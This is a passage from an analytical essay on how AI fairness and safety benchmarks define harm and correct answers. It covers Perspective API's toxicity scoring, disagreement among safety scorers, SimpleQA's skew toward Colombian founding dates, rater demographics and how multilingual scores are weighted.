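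5. **The people left out.** Adivasis, the Indigenous peoples of South Asia, face discrimination that this pair of farmers can't reveal. A Dalit woman may also face a stereotype that affects neither Dalit men nor Brahmin women.

The finished item has the same fault as the original, because a prejudiced model can still notice that the passage gives no answer. A better test would have the model approve or refuse loan applications that differ only in the applicant's caste, then compare the decisions. This would measure unfair allocation, a harm that Blodgett and colleagues found researchers often mention but rarely measure.

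Even a good caste benchmark might change little. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that American campaigns against facial recognition succeeded partly because researchers had access to data and commercial systems, companies were fairly responsive to complaints, journalists investigated, and some officials understood the technology. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit had several of these advantages. The interviews suggested that India had fewer journalists, researchers and activists able to question important AI systems, and that users there had poor ways to get mistakes corrected. Half the population also had no internet access, so the available data mostly described better-off people, typically middle-class men. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that only localising a model's fairness in these conditions can be "window dressing".

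The 36 interviewees had 10 to 30 years of relevant experience, so they are a good source for categories that Western researchers miss. But their views can't show how most Indians would define a fair answer. All the interviews were in English, and 25 of the interviewees were men.

### How one company defined toxicity

Perspective API became a world standard for measuring toxicity, though nobody set out to make one. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free program that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, and attributes its spread to its price, its speed, its 18 languages and Google's reputation. Once the main evaluation suites included it, researchers also had to use it to compare their results with other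 people's.

Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment had two halves: the comment had to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and it had to be likely to drive people out of the conversation. But raters labelling the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of this definition. A reply such as "That's nonsense, read the report" is rude but might not make anyone leave. It would then fall outside the public definition, but a rater could still label it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity generally drives people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

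The score is also easy to misread. Jigsaw scaled it on a set of comments, half of which were toxic. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in this set were toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where one comment in 50 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of even, so the same score means odds of 4 to 49, or a chance of about 7.5%. Researchers often counted everything above a cut-off such as 0.7 as toxic, and many did not report their cut-off.

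Jigsaw's own early tests showed that the program rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it too often flagged African-American English, posts by and about LGBTQIA+ people, and reclaimed slurs. It also missed much hatred against marginalised groups. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders could measure these errors but not trace their causes, because Jigsaw did not publish who its raters were or how they had worked.

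Jigsaw retrained the program from time to time without letting users stay on an old version. When researchers rescored the prompts in a widely used toxicity benchmark, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in a well-known comparison.

The errors mattered more because Google and DeepMind used Perspective to remove text it rated as toxic from training data, and researchers then used it to grade finished models. If the filter removes a large share of the posts in African-American English, the model will learn less of the dialect and write less of it, and Perspective will give the model a better toxicity score for that reason.

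Jigsaw deserves some credit for publishing the "gay man" result itself and running a public competition to reduce such errors, which few companies would do. In realistic tests, Perspective was poor at detecting hate speech but better than the models that academics had built. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are better documented than most because it was unusually open, and that closed competitors may be worse.

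Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Some newer filters, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, apply a written policy that the user supplies, so a forum for rape survivors and a forum for rap lyrics can use different rules. But as Hartmann and colleagues point out, whoever writes the policy then defines harm, and people track changes to these policies no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model.

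### Different scores from the same rules

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked whether other benchmarks define their subjects any better. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. Just over half the papers gave evidence or an argument that their test measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

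These percentages are rough, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. A definition can also be contested without being bad. Designers can fix a missing definition by writing one, but if "harmless" is a thick concept, every definition of it will be contested, and the best they can do is state which one they use.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Most (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Just 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they separated them.

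Yu and colleagues suggest weighting safety benchmark scores by how often people make each kind of request. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 4.9% of test prompts about hate and 15.2% of those about sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, hate made up 0.14% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 7 failures per 100,000 requests for hate and about 900 for sexual content. Their published table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs. The adjustment is useful for planning, but giving more weight to common requests is itself a value judgment. Abuse aimed at a group that makes up 1% of users will usually be rare, so it will add little to the adjusted score however badly it hurts them.

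Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five benchmarks that start from similar definitions of harm. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with a model. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is an AI judge with its instructions. They gave all five sets of prompts to 13 openly available models and had every scorer judge every answer. The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions. The models' answers are the same in every row.

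| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer with no refusal | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial help that breaks the policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A company could truthfully report that its model was unsafe 12% or 97% of the time. Across the study, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because they tested so few models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model in the middle, adapted for finance, moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the prompts and the scorer.

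They also compared categories of harm. If five benchmarks all measure privacy, they should rank models on privacy in a similar order, and those rankings should match each other more closely than they match the rankings for other categories within the same benchmark. This was narrowly true for fraud, where the average correlation was 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 within them. (A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.) For privacy the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, for political campaigning 0.37 and 0.76, and for hate, harassment and violence 0.39 and 0.72. In these three categories, a model's rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on the kind of harm.

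The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers. For example, when a model explained how data breaches expose private information, some scorers penalised any real explanation and others penalised only instructions that someone could follow. HarmEval's prompts caused the most disagreement. Its makers had kept prompts that scored above 0.7 on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, which favoured offensive wording over requests with a clearly harmful answer. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity thus influenced a benchmark meant to test something broader.

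### Poor definitions or other people's definitions

Measurement specialists think most of these faults can be repaired. Bean and colleagues' checklist tells designers to define what they are measuring, list what the definition leaves out, choose representative items, report uncertainty and study the errors. Some evidence suggests that this kind of care works. Ordinary safety tests reward a model for refusing everything, so several teams built separate tests for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that one of them, OR-Bench, ranked models much as other over-refusal tests did and quite differently from tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

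Branford and Kraft doubt that better measurement is enough. Researchers have been publishing the defects of benchmarks for years, yet companies still use benchmarks to promote their models just as keenly, so the authority of benchmarks can't rest on quality alone. Branford and Kraft attribute it partly to the prestige and commercial advantage that high scores bring. They concede that benchmarks also stay in use because there is no better alternative, a more benign explanation that fits the history of Perspective quite well.

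The two diagnoses explain different things, but they often come from the same people. Hanna Wallach, whose four levels of measurement separate a concept from its score, co-wrote the 2020 survey that called for new power relations with affected communities. Angelie Kraft co-wrote both *The Benchmark Trap* and the study of Perspective.

The same answers can be scored as 12% or 97% unsafe, and only the measurement diagnosis explains why. All five scorers started from similar company rules, so a difference in who held power can't explain the gap. No one seems to have planned for BBQ to reward reasoning either, although developers benefit if each more capable model also looks less biased.

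Better measurement does not fix a poor definition of harm. Suppose Jigsaw had followed the whole checklist and built a program that predicted perfectly how many readers a comment would drive away. On a hypothetical forum with 900 white readers and 100 Black readers, a post in African-American English drives away 30% of the white readers and none of the Black readers. The program correctly predicts a loss of 270 readers, or 27% of the total, and the forum removes the post. Defining harm by how many readers leave suits a publisher that wants to keep its audience, but it disadvantages anyone the majority dislikes.

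The power diagnosis also better explains what the benchmarks leave out. Even if Khan and Hadfield-Menell's five benchmarks agreed perfectly, they would cover only the kinds of harm that AI companies had chosen to write into their rules for customers. Those rules concern what customers do with a model, so they are unlikely to cover the pay of the people who labelled its data. Bean and colleagues' checklist would not reveal this gap either, because they ask designers to describe their raters and acknowledge what they exclude, but not to say who chose the definition of harm or whether the people it affects would accept it. Yu and colleagues come closer by advising designers to state whose values decide what counts as harm.

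Every definition reflects the views of whoever wrote it, however, including one written by Dalit activists or imposed by an elected government, and the activists might overlook Adivasis. The critics' case therefore depends on whether other people's definitions would change the results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's method makes this fairly easy to check because it reuses one set of answers for every scorer. Dalit activists could write a sixth scorer for the answers about hate. If it ranked the models as the companies' rules do, a buyer choosing a model would lose little by relying on the companies' definition. Otherwise, the answers on which the scorers disagreed would show what that definition had missed.

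## Whose answers count as right

If Dalit activists wrote their own scorer for hate speech, they would still have to decide which answers count as right. These reference answers usually come from documents or from raters. With documents, a point of view enters when someone chooses which facts to ask about and which sources to accept. With raters, the point of view depends on who they are, what the client told them to look for, and how their votes are combined.

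Some benchmarks mix the two. *CommunityFact* (2026), a misinformation benchmark, labels claims true or false using Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X add to posts. It uses only notes that other users found helpful. Its makers checked a sample and found that 90.3% of the labels matched independent verdicts.

### Questions with one indisputable answer

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 to test whether language models answer short factual questions correctly and decline to answer instead of giving a wrong one. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how raters wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single, indisputable answer that would never change and a web page to support it, and at least one of four OpenAI models had to get it wrong. A second rater then answered the question without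 seeing the first rater's answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or if all the sources came from one website.

These rules catch many errors. Wei and colleagues had a third rater answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated that about 3% were faulty, in some cases because reputable sources contradict each other. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. But the rules also favour facts published online, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

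*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, September 2026) audited all 4,326 questions and found that 362, or 8.4%, concerned the Global South, where most people live. Of these, 128 were about Colombia, and 117 of those asked for the founding date of a municipality, such as Sonsón in Antioquia. Without the questions about Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

Zahra and colleagues attribute the questions about when Colombian towns were founded to one contributor's "preoccupation". Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had already counted 119 such questions and also suspected a single rater, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this because the company published no rater IDs. Haas and colleagues blamed badly designed incentives. A rater who has to produce questions that a chatbot gets wrong can quickly write dozens by changing the town's name, even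 with no interest in Colombia.

The Google team's cleaned-up version has 1,000 questions, no two of which share a source, and developers still use it. *Thomson* (2026), for example, includes it in a set of tests for AI models meant to serve national needs. While making it, Haas and colleagues also removed 809 questions because the publishers of the questions' sources restrict AI companies' web crawlers. That respects the publishers' wishes, but the facts a model has to know then depend partly on websites' AI policies.

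### How far to trust the audit

Besides counting countries, Zahra and colleagues used an automated procedure to score every question from 0 to 2 on six features that might make it culturally narrow. Two people scored 52 of the questions by hand, then discussed the scores they disagreed on. In the table, an agreement of 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative figure is worse than chance.

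| Feature of the question | Questions with the feature | Agreement between the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a Western setting | 13.9% | 0.44 |
| Relies mainly on English-language sources | 100% | 0.57 |
| Demands a single answer | 24.0% | 0.94 |
| Treats individuals as the only agents | 6.7% | −0.24 |
| Omits the Global South or shows it through a colonial lens | 7.9% | −0.40 |
| Excludes oral or community knowledge | 12.9% | 0.76 |

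This part of the audit is weak. The two people agreed less than chance would predict on individualism and on the Global South, even after discussion. The automated procedure also missed obvious cases. OpenAI required every question to have a single indisputable answer, yet the procedure detected that requirement in only 24% of the questions.

The score for English-language sources is the biggest problem because every question got a 1, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. Under the audit's rules, a 1 means that alternatives to English sources exist, but according to the paper's abstract, every question requires English-language verification. All 600 prompts in a separate sample of chatbot conversations also got a 1, though many were not in English and none had a reference answer to verify.

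In the paper's main comparison, SimpleQA questions averaged 1.78 out of 12 for cultural narrowness, against 0.64 for 50 questions that the researchers wrote to be more inclusive. The score for English-language sources accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap. On the other five features combined, the averages were close, at 0.78 and 0.64.

The counts are still sound, because anyone can download the questions and repeat them, and the Google team's independent count of the founding dates was almost the same. They show that SimpleQA has few questions about the Global South and that a third of those are about founding dates in Colombia. How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is used for. OpenAI wanted hard questions to test whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge. Obscure founding dates do that quite well, but they are a poor test of whether a model would be useful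 in Colombia.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is a better guide. Its 1,042 questions cover ten areas of law, including labour law (87 questions) and family law (93), and contributors wrote questions in their own fields. In a count of questions by country, a question about dismissal from a job and one about the founding of Sonsón would each count as one Colombian question.

### Translating an American exam

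To test a model in many languages, developers often translate an English benchmark, usually MMLU. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including American history, accounting and law. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and mark those that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three annotators reviewed each question, and a mark counted if at least half of them gave it.

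By this standard, 28% of the questions needed such knowledge. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of those that needed cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture, mostly that of the United States, and 1.1% concerned African cultures.

Even a perfect translation of a benchmark would not change whose answers count as right. In one MMLU subject, Moral Scenarios, the model has to judge actions by "moral standards in the US". A Swahili translation would still test whether the model knows American morals. A Kenyan developer might want to know that, but the result would be little guide to how the model would advise a Kenyan family.

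Poor translation also adds errors. Professional translators changed 38.5% of the machine translations they reviewed in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Volunteers changed 17.7% in 11 other languages, but Singh and colleagues think the rate was lower because the volunteers had less time and money, not because the translations were better. A model may fail a question in Telugu because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because the translated question makes no sense.

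Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the full sample, on the questions that needed cultural knowledge, and on the rest. Compared with the full-sample ranking, models changed rank an average of 5.7 times per language on the first group of questions and 3.4 times on the rest. They conclude that translated MMLU distorts rankings.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. The questions without cultural content make up 72% of the full sample, so rankings based on them are bound to resemble the overall ranking. Science, technology and mathematics also supply 45% of these questions but only 2.9% of the cultural ones, which come mostly from the humanities. A model that is good at philosophy and bad at algebra would therefore rank higher on the cultural questions even if it had no more cultural knowledge than other models. Comparing the two kinds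 of question within a single subject would be fairer.

### What benchmarks mean by culture

Many newer benchmarks test culture on purpose. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, a review presented at EACL, a European conference on language technology, examined 20 of them and found four ideas of what culture is:

- Knowledge: facts about such things as foods and holidays.
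- Preference: the moral or social attitudes that a group shares, usually taken from surveys.
- Dynamics: what people do with language and customs in a particular situation.
- Bias: the stereotypes that a system repeats about a group.

Most prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference. A knowledge question might be what guests bring to a funeral, and a preference question might be whether it is rude to come with nothing. A test of cultural dynamics might measure how a chatbot helps a family plan a funeral when a grandmother wants the old rites and a born-again son refuses to attend them. Anthropologists would recognise what this last test covers as culture, but it is the hardest to score because a good answer can take many forms.

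AlKhamissi and colleagues list six recurring faults. Benchmark makers draw on websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male, treat countries as cultures, let a few annotators stand for a whole group, reduce moral reasoning to survey scales, assume that members of a culture agree, and strip away context. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Six of the benchmarks use the majority vote as the correct answer. One of these, Social Chemistry 101, counts the most common answer as correct even though people gave quite different reasons for their judgments.

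The reviewers picked the 20 benchmarks by hand and don't claim they are typical. They mainly recommend that social scientists help run such projects from the start and that datasets record disputes instead of settling them. This would make benchmarks slower to build and harder to summarise in one number, which is probably why so few designers do it.

### What raters are told to look for

Most people who label test items are contractors or gig workers. Branford and Kraft describe low and unstable pay, isolation and psychological distress. In such jobs, the client decides what counts as a good label, and a rater who disagrees has little reason to say so.

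Google's DICES dataset shows how this works in unusual detail. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) had raters judge conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that the raters received a standard wage that complied with living-wage laws, but withholds the amount, citing privacy.

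The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" meant an unsafe label. Several questions concerned hatred or serious physical harm, but one was about whether the chatbot had engaged with or played down a controversial topic, and another about whether it had promoted a brand or a celebrity. A rater who thinks chatbots should discuss abortion would have to either label a thoughtful discussion of it unsafe or ignore the instructions. The final label therefore combines the raters' opinions with the company's policy, and nobody can fully separate them afterwards.

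Google's safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters, labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The experts may have noticed dangers that other people missed, or they may have applied company policy more strictly. Either way, a chatbot would get a noticeably better safety score from the public than from the company's staff.

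Quality control can also remove unpopular opinions. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable. They flagged people who worked suspiciously fast or slowly, gave the same answer repeatedly, or disagreed with the others unusually often, then checked each one by hand. The manual check was important because a careful rater with unpopular views can disagree with the others as often as one who clicks at random.

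### When groups disagree

In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 36% of the 25 white raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

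With 104 raters from several groups, the majority called the reply unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues note that most projects use only three to five raters per item. If three raters come from a population in which 36% would call the reply unsafe, the chance that at least two of them will is about 30%. If the share is 70%, the chance is 78%. The reference answer could therefore depend on which raters the company happened to hire.

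In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found smaller differences. They collected ratings of chatbot replies to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Black raters rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white raters did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did. Age, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings.

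People also disagreed a lot within their own group. On the scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, and no group in the study scored above 0.44. It would be a mistake to treat one woman's ratings as what women think, or to assume that a mixed panel of five represents anyone outside the panel.

Ali and colleagues then trained models on the ratings, and training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Keeping every rating also gives a model more examples to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups considered some recognisable kinds of content unsafe that the majority labelled safe. The groups whose views the majority overruled least, such as white people and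 women, had the most raters.

PRISM, another dataset, records more about who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 participants, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they came from 75 countries, wrote down their values and how they wanted an AI to behave, and then rated replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous profile, so other researchers can recalculate the results for a particular group, such as older people or participants from one country. But all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, which excludes most people in many of the 75 countries.

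### One item and ten raters

A small example shows how much the counting rule can matter. Ten raters judge whether a joke is harmful. Two of the eight raters in group A say yes, as do both raters in group B, the target of the joke.

By majority vote, the reference answer is "safe", because only 4 out of 10 (40%) called the joke harmful. If the designer instead gives the two groups equal weight, the average of group A's 25% and group B's 100% is 62.5%, so the reference answer becomes "harmful". A model that refuses to tell the joke would then be marked right instead of wrong.

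Each rule is reasonable for a different purpose. If group B makes up a fifth of a forum's users, 40% is the best estimate of the share of users who would call the joke harmful. Weighting the groups equally suits a designer who thinks a joke's targets should have as much say as everyone else combined. Here, that gives each rater from group B four times the weight of a rater from group A.

Equal weights also make the result fragile. If one of the two raters from group B changes their mind, the average falls to 37.5% and the joke is safe again. Even if only half of group B would find the joke harmful, two randomly chosen members would both say so a quarter of the time. The obvious improvement is to hire more raters from group B, perhaps 20 instead of two. The designer can also publish the two shares, 25% and 100%, next to the label. (Combining the scores of several tests raises similar problems.)

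### The voters of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena doesn't use reference answers. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, so the people who choose to use it decide what counts as a good answer.

Zahra and colleagues randomly sampled 600 conversations from a public collection connected with the site and compared their languages with estimates of internet users' languages.

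| Language | Conversations | Internet users |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 4.8% |

These figures are out of date because the collection dates from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that newer data would be better. They attribute the shares of internet users to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but their reference list gives only the website Internet World Stats. The table is good evidence that the site's early users wrote mostly in English, but it can't show who votes in 2026.

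An imbalance of this size can reverse a ranking, but only if speakers of different languages prefer different models. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of English votes and 40% of votes in other languages. If 76.3% of votes are in English, X wins about 55% of all votes. If only 25.9% are in English, X wins about 45% and Y moves ahead. If X won 60% in every language, the mix of languages would not affect the ranking. A separate ranking for each language would show whether preferences differ by language, but not where the people writing in English live.

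### Do facts vary by culture?

A sceptic might accept all this about jokes but object that facts, such as the year Sonsón was founded, do not vary by culture, so a model that gets them wrong is wrong everywhere.

The sceptic is right that a fully specified factual question has one correct answer, and critics weaken their case when they suggest otherwise. Zahra and colleagues object that SimpleQA's questions about dates ignore the Islamic, Ethiopian and Mayan calendars. But a date in the Ethiopian calendar refers to the same day as its Western equivalent. Rejecting it would be an ordinary scoring mistake, which the designer could fix by accepting both forms. Laws differ between countries, but a question about the notice period in Colombia has one correct answer, and a question that leaves out the country is incomplete.

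Even when every question has an objective answer, test designers still have to choose which facts to include, and that choice can change which models look best informed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *MSQA*, a test of 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages, each with a single verifiable answer. They found direct evidence in English for the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Among the models they compared on both MSQA and SimpleQA, a version of Qwen 3.5 Plus came second on SimpleQA and eighth on MSQA, while a version of GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third.

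MSQA leaves out Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that graded the answers, also scored highest. Because the questions are harder in some languages than in others, comparing two models' scores in Thai is safer than comparing one model's scores in Thai and Japanese. Chen and colleagues also accept that a model can know the facts about a culture and still apply them badly.

Designers must also decide which sources to accept. SimpleQA's raters needed a web page as a source, so even an accurate history told by elders in Sonsón could not supply an answer if nobody had published it. The rule is useful because a second rater can check a page, and oral histories can be wrong, as written ones can. A designer could accept recorded interviews when several independent speakers agree, and mark the questions that depend on them. This would admit more knowledge but require more checking.

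Questions of judgement, such as whether a joke about Dalits is harmful, are different because there is often no record to check. Some philosophers believe that such questions have answers that are true for everyone, and they may be right, but a vote among ten contractors following a company's guidelines is not a reliable way to find them. The vote shows how those ten people answered, and a benchmark designer can report it as that.

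A group can also be wrong about what harms it. If most members of a religious group called every criticism of their clergy harmful, a designer could reasonably overrule them to protect people who want to report abuse by priests. The designer should then publish the group's ratings and the reason for overruling them, so that members can dispute the decision.

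## How many scores become one

Once a benchmark has its questions and reference answers, its designers usually combine the results into one number. Counting raters' votes settles a single answer, whereas this step combines scores for whole languages, subjects or kinds of harm. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

*S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is a model's score on test *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight of that test. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each test's result counts. A plain average is a weighted sum with the same weight on every test.

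### Three languages and two models

Suppose model X scores 95 in English, 70 in Hindi and 50 in Swahili, and model Y scores 88, 80 and 74. Which model is better depends on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% English, 15% Hindi, 5% Kiswahili | **89.0** | 86.1 |
| Equal weights | 71.7 | **80.7** |
| Score in the worst-served language | 50 | **74** |

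The first rule suits a company that gets requests in those proportions and wants to know how often its model will answer well. It assumes that every request matters equally and that today's users are the right people to count. The second assumption is doubtful because people stop using a tool that fails them. If 60% of the Kiswahili requests disappear for this reason, X's overall score rises from 89.0 to 90.2, even though the model is no better.

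Weighting languages equally assumes that languages, rather than requests or people, deserve equal treatment. With the same users, each Kiswahili request now counts 16 times as much as an English one. *UniMax* (2023), a paper on choosing training data, raises the question of whether language is the right unit to equalise. Pikuliak and Šimko (2023) add in *Average Is Not Enough* that a plain average can favour dominant language families. In a benchmark of eight European languages and two African ones, for example, the European languages get 80% of the weight. A single language's score can also hide gaps between its speakers. In one set of question-answering results, performance was about 10% lower for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

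That comparison comes from *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021), which also proposes a formula for compromising between the first two rules. A language with *n* speakers gets a weight proportional to *n*^τ. When τ is 1, weights are proportional to the number of speakers, and when τ is 0, every language gets the same weight. If the 80, 15 and 5 in the example were shares of speakers, setting τ to 0.5 would give weights of about 59%, 26% and 15%, and Y would score 83.9 to X's 81.9. X would score higher only if τ were above about 0.67.

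The choice of τ also changes which languages most need work. Blasi and colleagues found that weighting languages by number of speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish among the priorities. An intermediate setting gave priority to large but badly served languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Oromo, and weights closer to equality gave priority to small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Researchers' own priorities didn't match any of these settings very well, since the wealth of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

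### Scoring by the worst-served group

The third rule in the table, worst-group scoring, ranks models by their lowest group score. It is an extreme form of weighting because, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, the mixture of groups that gives a model its lowest average puts all the weight on the group it scores lowest on. The rule therefore suits a designer who doesn't know who will use the model. Whatever the mix of the three languages, Y's average can't fall below 74, while X's could fall to 50.

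The drawback is that only the lowest score counts. A model that scored 75 in all three languages would beat Y because it would be one point better in Kiswahili, even though it would be 13 points worse in English and 5 points worse in Hindi. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports both worst-group accuracy and average accuracy weighted by group size, so readers can see this kind of trade-off.

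Lowest scores are also noisy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 languages, and the test has 100 questions per language. By luck alone, its lowest score will typically be about 72 or 73, and which language scores lowest will change with the set of questions. Averaging a few of the lowest scores helps. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that when there were many groups, selecting models by their three worst groups usually gave fairer results than selecting by the single worst.

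### Publishing the scores separately

A designer can avoid choosing one set of weights by publishing several results. *GlobalBench* (2023) gives a score weighted by number of speakers, a score that weights languages equally, and a measure of inequality between languages. The inequality measure adds information because better overall performance does not necessarily mean more equal performance, as Hu, Vulić and Korhonen found in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025).

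Separate scores can also show that the overall winner is the wrong choice for a particular user. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 220,000 questions, mostly from local exams, in 91 languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average, but another model scored higher in 36 languages. Only eight of those differences were statistically significant, so Gemini was still a reasonable choice for most languages.

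*MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) reports a larger change in rank. It compares models that produce text embeddings, the numerical summaries of text that search engines compare, on tasks written in Brazilian Portuguese. Among the 55 models that also appeared on a popular multilingual leaderboard, one ranked third there and 49th in Portuguese.

With the scores for X and Y side by side, a school in Mombasa can choose Y and a law firm in Chicago can choose X. A ministry that must buy one model for speakers of all three languages still has to decide how much each language counts. Publishing separate scores leaves that decision to the ministry, which may know its users better than the designer does, or may look only at the English column. The designer still makes part of the decision by choosing which languages get a column. Long tables are also hard to use. Pikuliak and Šimko point out that with 41 languages,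 even a reader who knows the linguistics will struggle to see the patterns.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends ordinary benchmarks while accepting most of the case against them. Hardt lists the ethical objections that benchmarks perpetuate biases about people and cultures, and that building them extracts labour from a marginalised workforce. "All of this is true," Hardt writes. Hardt also finds it persuasive that benchmarks give big technology companies an advantage. Benchmarks have still driven progress, and Hardt thinks this is because they rank models reliably, even though the scores don't carry over from one dataset to another.

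*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested ImageNet models on new pictures collected by much the same method as the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14%, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a much harsher test in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset with 1,000 categories, as many as ImageNet, and 1,000 pictures in each, but made it as different from ImageNet as they could in other ways. None of the categories came from ImageNet. Software chose the pictures from the web by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known image classifier designs, from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones, from scratch on the new pictures. They fixed the amount of tuning for every design in advance to avoid biasing the results towards the answer they expected.

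Accuracy was roughly 40 to 60%, compared with 57 to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. The relative gains also matched, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

This is a good answer to the criticism that ImageNet's odd categories and faulty labels sent computer vision in the wrong direction. It also weakens one worry about a few elite institutions supplying most datasets, because another institution's pictures would probably have favoured the same designs. But the nine designs spanned a decade, which makes them easier to rank than nine released in the same month, and Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller, older datasets. They also warn against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring what a model can do.

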